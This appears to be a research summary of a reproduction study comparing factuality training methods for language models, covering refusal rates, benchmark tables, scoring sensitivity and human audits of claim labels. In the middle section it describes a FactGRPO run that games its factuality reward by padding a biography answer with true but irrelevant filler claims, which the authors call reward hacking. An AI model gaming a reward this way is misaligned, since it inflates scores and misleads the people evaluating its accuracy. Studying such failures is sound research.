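Retraining KnowRL with the settings in the paper produced a model that refused only about 0.2% of the time late in training. The model refused nearly everything when the learning rate was ten times higher, as in the released code, or when the initial supervised stage was skipped. The reward alone evidently doesn't determine whether a model learns when to abstain.

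In Amatya and colleagues' reproduction, FAITH's reinforcement learning added an average of 0.3 points of precision. The model almost never refused to answer, although FAITH had classed 17% to 56% of the questions, depending on the dataset, as unknown to the model. The reproduction used only part of the training prompts and omitted the last stage, which corrects answers using retrieved passages. Amatya and colleagues wrote to all five research groups about such gaps, but only Dong and colleagues had replied by the time of the paper. They sent the missing data for the last stage but confirmed that the settings for Llama-3 were lost, so the complete system remains untested.

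FactGRPO was trained for only 400 steps in the common benchmark, about a tenth of the roughly 3,700 in the published work, so its small gain in precision is unsurprising. But the shorter training doesn't explain why the supervised stage, which comes before any reinforcement learning, also produced a smaller gain. Chen and colleagues reported that this stage alone raised biography precision from 25.9% to 36.5%. In the common benchmark, which used the same released data for that stage, precision rose only from 35.1% to 35.3%. Differences in scoring may account for part of this, since the same original model scored nine points higher in the reproduction.

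### The comparison on one model

For the common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues trained each method with an adapter, a small set of added weights that are trained while the original weights stay fixed. GPT-4o graded answers to 1,000 SimpleQA questions and 817 TruthfulQA questions. VeriScore used web search results to check longer answers, which were 495 biographies and responses to the 253 fact-seeking instructions called Alpaca-Fact.

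The table gives percentages, except for the claims, which are averages per biography. The last column counts only claims relevant to the request.

| Model | SimpleQA, right / wrong | TruthfulQA, right | Biographies, supported / all claims | Biographies, precision | Biographies, relevant F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.4 / 15.4 | 41.6 | 12.0 / 27.6 | 35.1 | 32.5 |
| FLAME | 3.2 / 11.7 | 42.4 | 10.6 / 23.5 | 33.8 | 32.4 |
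| FactAlign | 3.2 / 15.5 | 43.5 | 11.7 / 27.1 | 34.3 | 32.6 |
| KnowRL | 3.2 / 14.6 | 40.3 | 11.3 / 29.8 | 28.1 | 29.1 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2 / 53.4 | 23.1 | 10.1 / 25.4 | 34.2 | 34.2 |
| FAITH | 4.9 / 95.1 | 17.0 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 37.4 | 3.6 |

FLAME and FactAlign stayed close to the original model throughout. KnowRL's biographies were significantly less precise. FactGRPO and FAITH had the most correct answers on SimpleQA, but only because they attempted far more questions. FactGRPO declined 41% of the questions, compared with 81% for the original model, and gave more than three times as many wrong answers. It was trained on prompts that call for long answers, and its SimpleQA answers were almost five times as long as the original model's.

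Two results were significantly better than the original model's. One was FAITH's precision on biographies after irrelevant claims were removed, at 37.2% compared with 28.3%. But FAITH's biographies averaged three words, compared with 274 for the original model. FAITH's supervised stage trains the model on short reference answers, and the model learned to give short answers even when asked for a biography.

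Amatya and colleagues consider long answers part of FAITH's stated scope, which seems a little unfair because Dong and colleagues define their task as giving a "short-form answer". The SimpleQA result is harder to excuse, since SimpleQA's questions are short and the model got 95% of them wrong without declining to answer any.

The other exception is FactGRPO's F1@20 on biographies, which rose by 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1 when only relevant claims counted. This small gain depends on K, which Amatya and colleagues set to the median number of claims across an earlier group of models. If they had included the final FactGRPO run in that group, K would have been 23 instead of 20, and the gain would not have been significant.

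The type of algorithm made little difference. Most of the change in each model happened during the supervised stage, and the DPO or reinforcement learning that followed did not significantly change any benchmark score.

### Scoring choices that matter more than training

Chen and colleagues had already found that a factuality reward can encourage true but irrelevant statements, which Amatya and colleagues call filler claims. In an early FactGRPO run without a relevance reward, the model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez. It replied that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. The factuality part of its reward was 0.93 out of 1. Repetition can also raise a score, as when VeriScore counted "was a community leader" twice for the same person.

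Several choices about scoring changed the results more than most of the training did:

| Change in scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Count only relevant claims | Precision falls by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact |
| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Replace GPT-4o with another judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels change |
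| Raise K from 5 to 29 | The original model's F1@K on biographies falls from 0.44 to 0.33 |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on Alpaca-Fact rises from 10% to 78% |

The first two rows exclude FAITH because it produced too little text to compare. Of the other four methods, KnowRL changed biography precision by seven points, and the other three each changed it by less than two.

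The choice of evidence also affected the comparison between models, so the finding of no gain depends partly on that choice. FactGRPO's biographies were slightly less precise than the original model's when checked against web search results, but significantly more precise when checked against Wikipedia. Web search is probably the better test of truth, because a person's Wikipedia article may omit true claims, and it supported only about two fifths of the claims that web search supported.

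The choice of judge mattered less for the main conclusion. With the open model gpt-oss-120b as judge, most TruthfulQA scores rose by several points, but FactGRPO and FAITH still did far worse than the original model.

The filler claims are evidence of a real gap in FactGRPO's reward, and Amatya and colleagues describe the result as reward hacking. There is weaker evidence that training made the problem worse. Among the models that wrote at length, 36% to 46% of each model's biographies contained filler, and FactGRPO was at the bottom of that range. On Alpaca-Fact, though, removing irrelevant claims lowered FactGRPO's precision more than any other model's.

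### What people found in 300 claims

Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, 50 from each of the six models, without seeing the automatic labels. For each claim they judged whether the search results supported it and whether it was relevant. Both decided that 24 of the 300 were not claims.

The two annotators agreed with each other about web support on 78% of the claims they both judged, with a kappa of 0.50. Where they agreed, VeriScore's verdict matched theirs 84% of the time. Its mistakes were mostly in one direction: people confirmed 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. If those rates applied to every claim, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to a true precision of roughly

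0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57.

This is only a rough guide, because the sample deliberately contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, and of relevant and irrelevant ones. Still, it suggests the models were considerably more accurate than their scores indicate.

The relevance labels had a similar bias. People agreed with the filter on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the filter probably overstates how much of the text was filler. The comparison between models depends on VeriScore making the same mistakes for every model, and an audit of just 50 claims per model can't show whether it does.

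### What the null result can refute

In their common benchmark, Amatya and colleagues tested each method under worse conditions than the method's inventors had used. They trained one eight-billion-parameter model once per method, using small adapters and shorter runs. Chen and colleagues, for example, had trained all of their model's weights on 40 H100 GPUs. The results could change with another random seed, a larger model or a longer run.

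The benchmark also left out FLAME's central idea, which is to use the model's own answers in the supervised stage. It instead reused answers written by Llama-2-70B and by people. Lin and colleagues had shown why this matters in an experiment with biographies. When DPO used pairs of Llama-2-7B's own biographies, ranked by FActScore, the model scored 41.6. It scored only 23.5 when the preferred biographies came from the same model with access to retrieved passages, even though those biographies were more accurate.

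The baseline is also hard to beat. Meta had already aligned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, whereas FLAME claims to do less damage than ordinary alignment when both start from the same pretrained model. A method could do that and still not improve a model that is already aligned.

Some of the runs also failed to raise the reward they were training on. FactGRPO's average reward rose by only 0.014 over 400 steps, far less than it varied between batches. When Amatya and colleagues scored the trained models' answers with each method's own reward, FLAME's answers scored lower than the original model's, and KnowRL's scored about the same. These runs are evidence that the methods are hard to get working, but they can't show whether a higher reward would have led to fewer false statements.

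The results are strong evidence against expecting the published gains from a low-compute run on an already aligned model. With nearly 500 biographies, the 21-point improvement in biography precision that Chen and colleagues reported would have been obvious, though a gain of one or two points could have gone unnoticed.

Other outside evidence comes from researchers who used an earlier method as a baseline for their own. Ren and colleagues applied FactTune to a reasoning model and found that wrong answers on SimpleQA fell from 76% to 43%, but correct answers also fell, from seven to one out of 300. Lin and colleagues tried factuality-only DPO, which they describe as similar to FactTune, on Llama-2-70B. It reduced errors per biography from 26.8 to 23.9 and correct facts from 21.1 to 19.8. Tian and colleagues had reported more correct claims and less than half as many incorrect ones with a smaller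 Llama-2. These comparisons are consistent with the results on the common benchmark, but researchers have little reason to tune a rival method carefully, and FactTune was not designed for short questions.

None of the four shared tests gives the model a document to follow. They measure agreement with web pages or reference answers, so the null result concerns factuality, not consistency with a source. According to human raters, Roit and colleagues' entailment reward and Pham and colleagues' credit for authored sentences both reduced unsupported content, but the null result doesn't show whether another group could reproduce those reductions.
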